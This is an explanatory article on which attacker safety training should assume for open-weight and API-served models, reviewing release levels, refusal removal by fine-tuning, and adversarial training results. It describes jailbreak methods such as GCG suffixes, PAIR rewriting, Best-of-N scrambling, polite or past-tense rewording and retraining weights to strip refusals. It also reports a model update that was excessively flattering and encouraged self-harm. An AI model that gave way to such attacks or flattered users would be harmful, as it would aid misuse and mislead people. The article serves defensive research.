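# Which attacker safety training should assume for open-weight and API-served models

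## What can an attacker do under each way of releasing a model?

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help making a weapon or breaking into a computer. How much protection a refusal gives depends on what someone who wants the harmful answer can do to the model, which depends largely on how the developer released it. An API-served model stays on the developer's computers, and people can reach it only through a chat application or an API, an interface through which other programs send requests. If the developer publishes the model's parameters, it is an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and change.

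Strong open-weight and API-served models both exist in late 2026. Amazon (2026) released the weights of its model Ergo on 1 December and compared it with other open-weight models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and Mistral Large 4. It also compared Ergo with API-served models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On DeepSWE, a test of programming tasks, Kimi scored 77.9% and Opus 71.3%. On Amazon's own programming tasks, which the company had kept out of Ergo's training, Opus scored 85.3% and Kimi 58.6%. An attacker who uses only open-weight models therefore loses some capability, but not much on some tasks.

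### Weights, gradients and refusals

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine what output it produces for a given input. Training sets them. The developer feeds the model some text, measures with a single number (the loss) how far the model's prediction fell from the text that actually came next, and computes the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the weights would most increase that number. Then the developer moves the weights a small step the opposite way. With weights *w*, loss *L* and step size η, one step is

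*w* ← *w* − η∇*L*(*w*)

and a training run repeats it a great many times. The formula works for any loss. A company can use it to make a model better at tax law, and a person who holds the weights can use it to make the model stop refusing. The same person can also compute a gradient for the input instead of the weights, and so learn which changes to a prompt would push the model towards a particular answer.

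Fine-tuning is further training of this kind on a smaller set of chosen examples. Google Cloud, which offers customers fine-tuning for Google's Gemini models, describes the supervised version as adjusting the weights to shrink the difference between the model's predictions and a set of labelled answers. Refusal training is fine-tuning too. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers usually do it by showing the model demonstrations of good behaviour, then training it towards outputs that human annotators rate highly. The model's tendency to refuse is therefore stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned, and later training can overwrite it.

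Most developers of leading models add adversarial training, in which they create attacks on the model and train it to handle them. They also put safeguards around the model by filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring for misuse, and banning accounts that break the rules.

### What a threat model specifies

A threat model specifies the goal, knowledge, access and budget of the attacker a defence should withstand. The attacker might want a single forbidden answer, or a model that will answer every forbidden question from now on. Knowledge covers what the attacker has found out about the defence. An attacker who knows how a filter works can design an attack to get around it, which researchers call an adaptive attack.

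An attacker's budget means money, computing time, skill and the number of attempts. Suppose a refusal fails at random on one attempt in a thousand. The chance of at least one failure in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or about 1% for ten attempts and 63% for a thousand. A developer who tests each harmful request ten times would probably call this model safe, even though an attacker running a script would probably get past the refusal within an afternoon.

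The developer has little say over the attacker's goal or knowledge. Access is different, because the developer grants it.

### The release spectrum

Seger and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, called the choice between open and closed models a false dichotomy and pointed to an earlier scheme by Irene Solaiman that places release options on a gradient from fully closed to fully open. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises another early idea, Shevlane's "structured access", as offering a model through a controlled interface so that the developer can enforce its policies, monitor use and revoke access.

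The current version of the spectrum from Bengio and colleagues has seven steps: a fully closed model, which outsiders cannot use at all; hosted access through an application; API access; API access to fine-tuning; downloadable weights; weights with data and code under a restrictive licence; and everything without restriction. Apart from the fully closed model, these steps give an attacker one of three levels of access, which are sending queries, fine-tuning through an API, and holding the weights. A chat application and an API both let the attacker send queries, though an API makes it easier to send thousands. The last three steps all provide the weights, and a licence is unlikely to restrain someone who intends a crime.

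| Level of access | Steps on the release spectrum | What the attacker can do | What the provider can still see and stop | Safeguards that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query access | Hosted application; API | Send inputs, read outputs, try again | Sees inputs and outputs; can block an answer, ban an account, patch or withdraw the model | Refusals, filters, monitoring, bans |
| Fine-tuning access | API access to fine-tuning | Also have the provider train the model on the attacker's data | Sees the training data and later queries; can reject the data, test the result or close the account | Filters, monitoring, bans; refusals only as far as they survive the training |
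| Weight access | Downloadable weights, with or without data and code | Also compute gradients, edit the model's internals, retrain it unsupervised and pass on copies | Sees nothing on the attacker's machine; hosting sites can take down a download page | Refusals until the attacker removes them; gaps in the model's knowledge |

Safety testers often describe access as black-box, grey-box or white-box, as *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) does. Black-box access corresponds roughly to query access and white-box to weight access, while grey-box covers many kinds of access in between.

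To compare the levels using a harmless example, suppose a developer has trained its model to refuse all questions about baking sourdough bread. The model's early training data included thousands of bread recipes, so the model could answer if it did not refuse. Suppose also that one bakery has a secret recipe that appears nowhere in the model's training data.

### Query access

An attacker with query access who is refused a sourdough recipe can reword the question, claim to be a food inspector, or ask in a language that was rare in the training data. An input that succeeds is called a jailbreak. Bengio and colleagues mention a crowd-sourcing project that gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. They add that many of the best current models resist most of the familiar methods, but that people keep finding new ones.

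An API-served model runs on the provider's computers, so the provider has several more chances to stop an attacker after the model fails to refuse. A filter can block a harmful answer before it reaches the user. A monitor can flag an account that repeatedly asks about a prohibited topic, and staff can then ban it. An attacker who divides the task is harder to catch, for example by asking about ingredients in one conversation and temperatures in another, because each question is innocent by itself.

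Providers do catch people this way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm, from cyber operations to fraud. Anthropic says it used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. The report shows that a provider can detect and stop misuse, but it covers only the operations Anthropic noticed, so it doesn't show how much misuse goes undetected.

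### Fine-tuning access

Some providers also sell fine-tuning. In OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, the customer uploads a file of training examples, chooses a base model and picks a training method. The provider runs the training, and the customer then sends queries to the altered model without holding its weights.

Other services, such as Tinker from the lab Thinking Machines, give customers more control by letting them write their own training loop and loss function. The customer's code calls four functions, which generate text, compute gradients, update the weights and save the state of training, while Thinking Machines runs the hardware (*One Year of Tinker*, 2026).

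The sourdough attacker can now submit training examples in which an assistant answers questions about bread. If the training goes through, the model may stop refusing such questions, and the attacker would no longer need clever wording. An attacker who had the bakery's secret recipe could also include it in the examples, which would teach the model something it never knew.

But the provider can check the data before training and the model afterwards. OpenAI appears to do both, since customers on its community forum have reported jobs that it blocked for an "unsafe training file" and one that failed for generating unsafe outputs. Another customer complained that OpenAI rejected a file that had passed its public moderation tool. Even if the bad examples get through, the output filter still checks the altered model's responses and can detect a bread recipe.

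*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by Thinking Machines, places the risk of fine-tuning services between that of ordinary API access and that of open weights. It says these services allow worse misuse than queries alone, but are less risky than releasing the weights because the provider can monitor use, keep its guardrails and revoke access. This holds best when the weights are not available elsewhere. Tinker mostly hosts open-weight models, including ones from the Kimi, GLM, DeepSeek and Qwen families, so attackers it turns away can download many of the same models and train them on their own hardware, if they can get it.

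OpenAI is also reducing this kind of access. Bengio and colleagues gave its GPT-5 as their example of a model that customers can fine-tune. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning to new organisations in May 2026, and its remaining customers will be unable to start new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027.

### Weight access

Once an attacker has downloaded the weights, the provider no longer controls how the model is used. The attacker can run it on their own or rented machines, query it as often as they like, and leave out any filter that came with the download. If the model refuses a request, they can retrain it or edit the internal computation that produces the refusal. The provider can't screen the data they use for retraining. Many attackers can skip this work because thousands of models with the safeguards already removed are in circulation.

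The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts the safeguards in the same way. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says that monitoring, classifiers and bans all need control over access to the model, while refusal training travels with the weights but is often easy to reverse. In AISI's tests, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks, mostly in reverse engineering, but the testers got past the refusals without changing the weights, by asking again a few times.

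Access to one model's weights can also make other models easier to attack. Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers may study an open-weight model to find flaws it shares with a similar closed model, and that these flaws would be harder to find through the closed model's interface while its owner is watching.

Someone who steals the weights of an API-served model can also do everything in the bottom row of the table. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft as of December 2025, though they doubt that current security would stop the most capable states. Preventing theft is a job for computer security, and it seems odd to ask refusal training to do it.

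### How the levels nest

At each level, an attacker can do everything to the model itself that is possible at the level below, and more. A fine-tuning customer can also send queries, and someone who has the weights can do both without anyone's permission.

A refusal that withstood everything in W would also withstand everything in Q, given the same budget, so training every model against the weight-holding attacker would cover both attackers if it worked. Whether anyone can do that, and with what drawbacks, is a separate question. The reverse doesn't hold, because a refusal that no prompt can break might disappear after a short run of fine-tuning.

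The nesting also leaves out an attacker's choice between a stronger model with safeguards and a weaker one without them. In mid-2026 AISI found that the best open-weight models it had tested on hacking tasks performed about as well as the closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. The comparison covers only hacking, and AISI cautions against applying it to other fields. Still, a shorter gap gives attackers less reason to use the model with safeguards.

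### Release cannot be undone

In August 2025 OpenAI released both GPT-5, through its API, and gpt-oss, with open weights. It will shut down the original GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, but it has no comparable way to shut down gpt-oss. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) draws a similar contrast using an April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Outside testers found the updated model excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. If gpt-oss-120b had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published a better version, but people were downloading the existing one more than 3 million times a month.

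Taking a model off a hosting site does put off casual users, as Bengio and colleagues note. Determined ones can find a copy elsewhere.

The provider of an API-served model can start with a rough threat model and correct it after seeing what attackers do. The developer of an open-weight model has to choose a threat model before release, and it has to cover attacks that nobody has invented yet.

Many models are now offered first through an API and later as open weights. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) noted on 23 October that the model was available through Moonshot's API and that the company had promised to release the weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release on 5 November. Any safeguard that depended on Moonshot's servers therefore covered all access to the model for about two weeks.

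Z.ai took longer to release GLM-5.3. In August it gave access only to selected security partners in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen reported that the company cited safety as its reason for delaying the release of the weights. It listed protections that screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training stays with the model when someone downloads it. By December Amazon was listing GLM 5.3 as an open-weight model.

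A model can also be at two levels at once. Amazon serves Ergo through its Bedrock cloud service and also offers the weights on the hosting site Hugging Face (Millward, 2026, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*). Filters on Bedrock may stop careless or lazy attackers, but others can download the weights, so the relevant attacker is one who has them.

### Removing a refusal and adding knowledge

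An attacker may want to stop a model from refusing requests it already has the knowledge to answer, or to teach the model something new. Casper and colleagues count both as tampering, but the two need different defences.

In the first case, the attacker wants an ordinary sourdough recipe, which the model learned in training but refuses to give, so the attacker only has to remove the refusal. In the second case, the recipe is secret and the model never learned it, so removing the refusal only gets the attacker a made-up recipe. Someone would have to supply the real one, through fine-tuning or in the prompt, and an attacker who can do that already has it. The model might still help the attacker understand the recipe or fix a loaf that went wrong, and in a dangerous field that kind of help could be very useful.

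Thinking Machines tested the first case on their own open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. They fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests and measured their capabilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks. The compliant versions were no more capable than existing open-weight models. The lab released the weights on that basis, but stated that refusals are not a durable safeguard once weights are public. The test provides little evidence about an attacker who trains the model on specialist data.

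Developers can also try to leave dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. Moonshot said it cut hacking data before releasing the Kimi K3.1 Pro weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Thinking Machines considers this approach promising in biology, where much of the dangerous knowledge consists of specific protocols and results that a model learns from specific documents. It also concedes that a capable model might use general reasoning to work out what the developer removed.

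### Which attacker to simulate

Adversarial training requires developers to decide what the simulated attacker does, because they need concrete examples of failure to train against. The attacker could rewrite prompts, shift the model's activations by a small amount, or retrain the weights for a certain number of steps. Each choice uses computing time and may make the model worse at ordinary work, and success against one simulated attacker does not guarantee success against another.

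A developer that serves a model through an API can rely on filters, monitoring and bans to stop some attackers. Those safeguards stay on the developer's servers when it releases a model's weights, so if training can't stop an attacker, the developer can only keep the relevant knowledge out of the model or not release the weights. For each kind of release, the developer has to decide which attackers to simulate in training and which to leave to other safeguards.

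## Does training against small bounded perturbations stop the attacks people use?

Much of the research on adversarial training simulates an attacker who can change an input, or the numbers inside the model, by only a small, limited amount. People who type requests into a chatbot have no such limit. Training against the limited attacker still makes language models much harder to break with several automated attacks, including some that use only text. But these models often give harmful answers when an attacker uses wording that the training data did not cover.

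### Training against the worst case

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as one problem in which an attacker and a developer pull in opposite directions:

min over *w* of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of *L*(*w*, *x* + δ, *y*) ]

As before, *w* stands for the model's weights and *L* for the loss. The input *x* might be a photograph, stored as a list of pixel brightnesses, and *y* is its correct label. The attacker's change to the input is δ, which has one number for each number in *x*. Its size is ‖δ‖, and ε is the largest size allowed. E means the average over the training examples.

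In the inner part of the formula, the attacker looks for the permitted δ that maximizes the loss on each example. The developer then looks for weights that minimize the average of these worst losses.

A norm is a rule for measuring the size of δ, and researchers use several. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number, the ℓ2 norm is ordinary length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), and the ℓ0 norm is the count of numbers that changed. Changing two pixels by 0.3 each gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.3, an ℓ2 norm of about 0.42 and an ℓ0 norm of 2.

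Suppose a classifier recognises photographs of bread from two measurements. It multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds the results, and answers "bread" if the score is above zero. One photograph of a loaf has the measurements (1.0, 0.2), and the loss for it is ln(1 + e^(−score)). The attacker may change each measurement by up to 0.3. The two classifiers below have no negative weights, so the attacker raises the loss most by lowering both measurements, to (0.7, −0.1).

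| | Weights (1, 4) | Weights (1.5, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the original photograph | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Loss on the original photograph | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Score after the worst permitted change | 0.3 | 1.05 |
| Loss after the worst permitted change | 0.55 | 0.30 |

Ordinary training would select the weights (1, 4), which have the lower loss on the original photograph. Adversarial training would instead select (1.5, 0), which give no weight to the measurement that the attacker could exploit most. But this training doesn't account for an attacker who could lower the first measurement by 1.1. That change would bring the score down to −0.15, and the classifier would no longer label the photograph as bread.

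In a real network, nobody can calculate the worst δ directly from the weights, so training has to search for it. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent, which computes how the loss changes with the input, takes a small step that raises the loss, moves the result back within the limit if necessary, and repeats. The developer then updates the weights using the altered inputs.

If the loss is low for every permitted perturbation δ, no permitted attack can succeed, including attacks nobody has thought of. This is a much stronger guarantee than resistance to a list of known attacks. But the search can miss a harmful δ, so in practice the evidence for it comes from experiments. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues' network kept more than 89% accuracy against their strongest attacks. On CIFAR10, which contains small colour photographs, accuracy was 46%.

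### Why image researchers kept the changes small

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) traces the small bound on perturbations to a discovery by Szegedy and colleagues that pixel changes people could hardly see could change a good image classifier's answer. Mądry and colleagues chose their permitted changes to capture whether two images look alike to a person, and called better measures of similarity an important direction for later research.

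A small bound also makes scoring easy. If a photograph shows a loaf, every picture within a tiny distance of it also shows a loaf, so a researcher can label the altered pictures without looking at them. Gilmer and colleagues write that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy meant the bounded problem as an easy-to-evaluate toy problem and hoped that its solution would carry over to other problems.

### What attackers are free to do

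Gilmer and colleagues asked which real attackers would limit themselves to small bounded perturbations, and sorted attackers by what they can submit. The last column below applies their scheme to the sourdough model from the previous section, which has learned bread recipes but was trained to refuse to give them.

| What the attacker can submit | Example from Gilmer and colleagues | Counterpart for the sourdough model |
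|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation: a given input, with a change nobody can detect | None found | A given request, with a change no reader can see |
| Content-preserving perturbation: a given input, with any change that keeps its content | A pirated boxing match, cropped to get past a copyright detector | A given request, reworded or translated |
| Non-suspicious input: anything that looks genuine to a person | A disguise that gets a banned person past a camera and guards | Any conversation that a human reviewer would find ordinary |
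| Content-constrained input: anything that carries the attacker's content | Spam, or malware that still works | Any prompt that somehow asks for a sourdough recipe |
| Unconstrained input: anything at all | Fooling the face recognition on a stolen phone | Any string of characters |

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" found no real product, service or system in which the attacker would have to keep the changed input indistinguishable from the original. Yet well over fifty papers that presented their defences as security research assumed a similar constraint, in which the attacker receives a random input and can change it by at most ε.

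One common justification for defending against small perturbations was that an attacker could alter a stop sign almost invisibly, causing a self-driving car to misread it and crash. Gilmer and colleagues replied that the attacker could just knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. They also described a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes that the classifier misclassifies a random input. Many of the defences they reviewed raised the error rate on unaltered inputs, which made this attack more likely to succeed.

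They then attacked the digit classifier from Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had yet broken within its ℓ∞ limit. They changed only the background, with no limit on the size of the change, and left every digit readable. The classifier's accuracy fell to zero. Another attack drew a line across the digit at a random angle. It needed no access to the weights and found an error after a median of six queries.

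Someone who wants a sourdough recipe from a chatbot mostly belongs in the last two rows of the table. They can write any prompt they like and discard it if it fails, rather than having to make a small change to a random prompt they were given. A provider that watches for odd prompts and bans accounts may restrict them to the third row, but no provider can restrict them to the first.

Other researchers have defended the study of small bounded perturbations. *RobustBench* (2020), a benchmark for image classifiers, calls resistance to them necessary but not sufficient. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) treats this resistance as the foundation for resistance to other changes, and adds that nobody can formalise what makes two inputs similar in meaning. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) says one reason to study the problem is that it exposes a large gap between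 human and machine perception, which would matter even without attackers. Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, noted in their paper that work on small perturbations could be useful basic research.

An attacker who can make any change can also make a small one, so resisting that attacker seems to require robustness to small perturbations. But a developer who relies on bounded training needs the converse to be true, that a model which resists small changes will also resist large ones. Gilmer and colleagues found that the best solutions to the bounded problem had optimised its metric more or less directly and did not seem to generalise to other attackers.

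### From pixels to embeddings

An attacker can make a pixel in an image 1% brighter but can't make similarly small changes to text, because no word lies 1% of the way from "bread" to "cake". A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the attacker has to choose among whole tokens.

One well-known attack, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), adds a suffix of odd-looking tokens to a harmful request and uses gradients to choose which tokens to swap. The attacker needs the weights of some model to compute those gradients, though suffixes found on a small open-weight model sometimes also work on a large API-served one. The search is slow because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ suffixes of 20 tokens. R2D2, an early form of adversarial training for language models, ran this search during training. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous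 Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) measured 1,568 seconds for a single R2D2 weight update.

Xhonneux and colleagues proposed a faster method, continuous adversarial training, which perturbs token embeddings, the long lists of numbers that a model looks up in a table for each token before doing anything else. These numbers can change by small amounts, so projected gradient descent works on them much as it does on pixels. The researchers let each token's embedding move by up to 5% to 10% of the average embedding's size, depending on the model, and searched for the worst change δ in ten steps. Each update took 3.2 seconds, and the whole training used at least 299 times less computation than R2D2.

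The goal of the simulated attacker also changes. An image attacker usually wants any wrong label, while this one wants a particular harmful answer. The central part of the training problem is

min over *w* of E [ log *p*(harmful answer | *x* + δ) − log *p*(refusal | *x* + δ) ]

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to an answer, and δ is the permitted change that makes the harmful answer most likely. For the sourdough model, *x* would be a request for a recipe. The attacker nudges the embeddings of that request until the recipe becomes as likely as possible, and the developer then adjusts the weights to make the recipe less likely and the refusal more likely. One version of the method also trains on ordinary conversations, so that the model does not learn to refuse everything.

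Latent adversarial training makes the change further inside the model, in the hidden states, which are the numbers each layer produces after the lookup. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, perturbed the hidden states at four layers across the network, with a separate ℓ2 limit at each. They expected this to work better because hidden states represent more abstract features, so a small perturbation might bring out a whole unwanted behaviour instead of altering a word. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives typical settings for a later implementation, which kept each perturbation below 6.0 in the ℓ2 norm, searched for it in 16 steps, and fine-tuned the model for 500 steps.

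An API user cannot apply either kind of perturbation. The model looks up the stored embeddings for the user's tokens and computes the hidden states itself, so the user can reach only the points that some real text produces. Someone with access to the weights could insert altered numbers at any layer, but would have no reason to stop at ε and could retrain the model instead. The simulated attacker can therefore do things that an API user cannot, but far less than someone with the weights can.

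### A cheap stand-in for text attacks

The researchers who developed these methods train on perturbed embeddings because they take less compute to find than text attacks. They don't expect anyone to submit a perturbed embedding, but they hope that a model which resists every small perturbation of a harmful request will also resist the text an attacker might add to that request.

Xhonneux and colleagues found good evidence, on five small open-weight models, that training against small bounded perturbations helps stop the attacks people use. They tested against GCG and against attacks that produce more natural text, such as PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request until it works. PAIR succeeded on 40% of requests against a version of Zephyr trained with R2D2, and on 10% against a version trained against continuous perturbations. PAIR still succeeded quite often against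 two of the other models. When the researchers ran one of their training methods without any perturbations, the model gained no robustness, which suggests that the robustness came from the perturbations.

They also reported a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. Their p-value of 0.0075 follows from a correlation that high across only four data points, so it is weaker evidence than it may seem.

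Sheshadri and colleagues got similar results after combining refusal training with embedding and latent perturbations. On Llama3-8B, GCG's success rate fell from 20% to 1%, and the success rate of an attack that writes the opening words of the model's reply fell from 49% to 7%. They found the model relatively difficult to jailbreak by hand, but some prompts still worked.

*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on human-written jailbreaks, from a test of Zephyr on 40 harmful requests. The jailbreaks obtained harmful answers to 87.5% of the requests from the ordinary model, and to 2.5%, or one request, from the model with continuous training. The test used existing jailbreaks, so it does not cover someone who writes new ones after seeing what the defended model refuses.

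Zhang and colleagues' method, WARDEN, gives more weight in training to the examples on which the model does worst. It helped a lot where the earlier training had left many weaknesses. On Mistral-7B, it cut the average attack success rate of one method from 44% to 21%. WARDEN does not change the perturbation budget, and it can only reweight examples already in the training set.

### What theory can explain

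In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) address why training against perturbations that no text can produce should protect a model against text attacks. They prove a result for a much simpler model, a linear transformer, which has a language model's attention mechanism without the nonlinear parts. Its prompt contains *N* worked examples of a linear regression problem, and it has to predict the answer to one more. The attacker can alter each of the last *M* examples by up to ρ, which resembles adding an adversarial suffix to a request.

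Fu and Wang bounded the model's expected error under this attack:

error ≤ O( (1 + *M*ρ²/*N*²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) ) + O(1)

The σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding table, which measure how much it stretches its inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. O( ) omits constant factors. The size of the training perturbations, ε, appears only in the denominator, so for a fixed embedding table, a larger ε makes the first term smaller. Training against larger perturbations to the embeddings therefore gives a better guarantee against changes to the input itself.

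The size of the improvement depends on σ_min and ε. If σ_min is 1, raising ε from 0 to 1 halves the first term, but raising it from 0 to 0.1 lowers the term by only about 0.01%. The second term does not shrink. The proof also relies on a particular set of starting weights and replaces the training loss with a simpler upper bound. Finally, the result is only an upper bound on the error, so the bound can fall without the error falling.

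The theorem relates a training attacker who can make changes of size ε to the embeddings to a test attacker who can make changes of size ρ to the inputs. It does not cover someone who asks for a bread recipe by inventing a story about a grandmother's kitchen, because that is not a change of size ρ to a standard request.

Fu and Wang also trained six real language models and attacked them in six ways. Continuous training lowered the attacks' success rate in almost every case. On Vicuna-7B, GCG's success rate fell from 85% to 13% and PAIR's from 64% to 8%. They kept ε at 0.05, so they did not test whether a larger ε protects better. Xhonneux and colleagues had varied ε on one model, Gemma, and found that larger values went with more robustness and less usefulness.

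### Prompts outside the training set

Xhonneux and colleagues noticed a weakness in their own models while chatting with them. Most of the harmful requests in the training data were commands that began with phrases like "Tell me". The models refused these, but accepted the same requests when the researchers began with "Could you please". R2D2 had the same fault. The models had apparently learned to recognise a way of phrasing requests, so users could get past the refusals unintentionally by asking politely.

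Two members of that team, Günnemann and Schwinn, later worked on a study of the broader problem, *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026). The study began from the observation that a model may refuse an elaborate attack string but answer the same request when it is rephrased in the past tense or translated into a language that is rare in the model's training data.

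The remaining error of adversarial training can be divided into two parts, matching the two halves of the min-max formula. The first is poor coverage. The expectation E is an average over the training examples, but a developer cares about all the prompts that people might write, and a few hundred or thousand examples miss most of them. The second is weak local optimisation, where the search around a given example fails to find the worst perturbation δ. Continuous training addresses the second part. It thoroughly defends a small region around each training prompt but does little about the space between those regions.

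To measure coverage, Hu and colleagues needed natural-looking prompts that lead to harmful answers. They used a diffusion language model, which can fill in a gap anywhere in a text, whereas an ordinary language model writes from left to right and predicts an answer from a prompt. They fixed a harmful answer and had the diffusion model fill in the prompt before it. For the sourdough model, they would start from a reply that gives the recipe and generate the many questions that could have led to it.

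Hu and colleagues tested Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, both open-weight models, on 100 harmful requests. For each request they tried GCG, PAIR, and a method called Best-of-N that makes 1,000 versions of the request with random scrambling and capital letters. They also sent the plain request 1,000 times, and tried 1,024 prompts from the diffusion model. An automated judge scored the answers, and one harmful answer among all the attempts counted as a success. These are the success rates on Llama3-8B, in per cent:

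| Adversarial training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Plain request, repeated | Diffusion prompts | Any of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 |
| Continuous | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 |
| Latent | 9 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 94 | 94 |
| MixAT (continuous plus text attacks) | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 77 |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 4 | 23 | 88 |
| Distributional (diffusion prompts plus continuous) | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 |

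Continuous training worked very well against four of the five attacks. It cut GCG's success rate from 39% to 4% and completely stopped Best-of-N, which anyone can carry out by typing and which had succeeded on 99% of requests against the original model. But the diffusion prompts still succeeded on 88% of requests.

MixAT used real text attacks as well as perturbed embeddings in training, but the diffusion prompts still succeeded against it on 77% of requests, so including text attacks is not enough. Hu and colleagues suspect that MixAT fell short because its text attacks exploited quirks of one model. The diffusion prompts are closer to ordinary language, and those produced for Llama3-8B worked on other models much more often than GCG or Best-of-N prompts did. An attacker could therefore find effective prompts on an open-weight model and then send only a few of them to an API.

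### Training on better prompts

Hu and colleagues propose distributional adversarial training, which adds such prompts to the training set. For each harmful behaviour in a separate collection, they generated 1,000 prompts, tried them on the model, and kept the 16 that worked best, for a total of 1,600. They then ran continuous training around each one. The success rate of new diffusion prompts fell from 88% with ordinary continuous training to 32% on Llama3-8B, and from 92% to 14% on Qwen2.5-14B. The Llama model trained this way complied with harmless requests about as often as the one given ordinary continuous training, though both refused more of them than the original model.

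Hu and colleagues set ε to infinity in all of this training and in the continuous training they compared it with, so that they had one fewer setting to tune. They limited only the number of steps in the search for δ, to 20 for Llama3-8B and to 20 or 40 for Qwen2.5-14B. If small bounds were the main reason continuous training fails on natural prompts, removing the bound should have helped a lot, but the diffusion prompts still succeeded 88% of the time. This isn't a clean test, because the step limit still restricts how far the search can move δ. Still, training on a larger region around the same prompts appears to be a poor substitute for training on different prompts.

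Training on different prompts alone was not enough either. When Hu and colleagues trained on the diffusion prompts without perturbing the embeddings, the success rate of new diffusion prompts dropped to 23%, lower than the 32% against the full method. But Best-of-N succeeded on 88% of requests and GCG on 20%. An attacker who could pick any of the five attacks would have succeeded on 88% of requests, the same as against the model with continuous training alone. With both components, the figure was 36%. The perturbations cover small disturbances around a prompt and the generated prompts cover new wordings, and a model trained with only one of them is still easy to attack.

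The number and quality of the training prompts also mattered. In a test on Llama3-8B, training on 16 generated prompts per behaviour instead of one lowered the success rate of diffusion prompts from 54% to 22%. When Hu and colleagues trained on the 16 least effective prompts out of 1,000, the success rate was 61%, higher than the 54% with a single generated prompt. A developer who collects more paraphrases of harmful requests may gain little if the undefended model would already have refused most of them.

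Hu and colleagues also proved a bound on the error from training on generated prompts instead of the real distribution of prompts. If the loss never exceeds *M* in size, and *d* is the average distance between the two distributions on a scale from 0 to 1, the true risk and the risk on generated prompts differ by at most 2*Md*. With *M* = 1 and *d* = 0.1, the difference is at most 0.2. But nobody knows *d*, because nobody has the full distribution of prompts that could lead to a harmful answer. If *d* is close to 1, the theorem guarantees almost nothing, because both risks lie between −*M* and *M* and so can never differ by more than 2*M* anyway.

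### Generated prompts and human ones

The diffusion prompts are a proxy for what people write. The five attacks in the main comparison do not include past-tense or translated requests, the examples that motivated the work. Hu and colleagues also used diffusion prompts to train and attack their own model. The test requests came from a different collection, but the prompts probably share a style, which would make 32% better than the result against natural prompts from a new source. The 88% for continuous training doesn't have this problem, because that model never trained on diffusion prompts.

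A more realistic test would be harder to define. *Position* (2025), which argues that research on attacks against language models is making no progress, points out that progress was slow even on small perturbations of images. The problems that replaced them are harder to define, solve and evaluate. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) recommends that researchers also work on narrower problems where they can measure success. This is in tension with Gilmer's demand for realistic attackers. The diffusion test is a reasonable compromise, since other researchers can repeat it and its prompts look more like ordinary language than GCG suffixes do.

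Hu and colleagues' diffusion attack leaves out much of what a person can do. They used a fixed set of prompts and counted a success if any one of them worked. A person can read the refusal, guess what triggered it and try something else, or split the request across several conversations. But few people would try 1,024 prompts to get one answer.

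## What do people who misuse models actually do?

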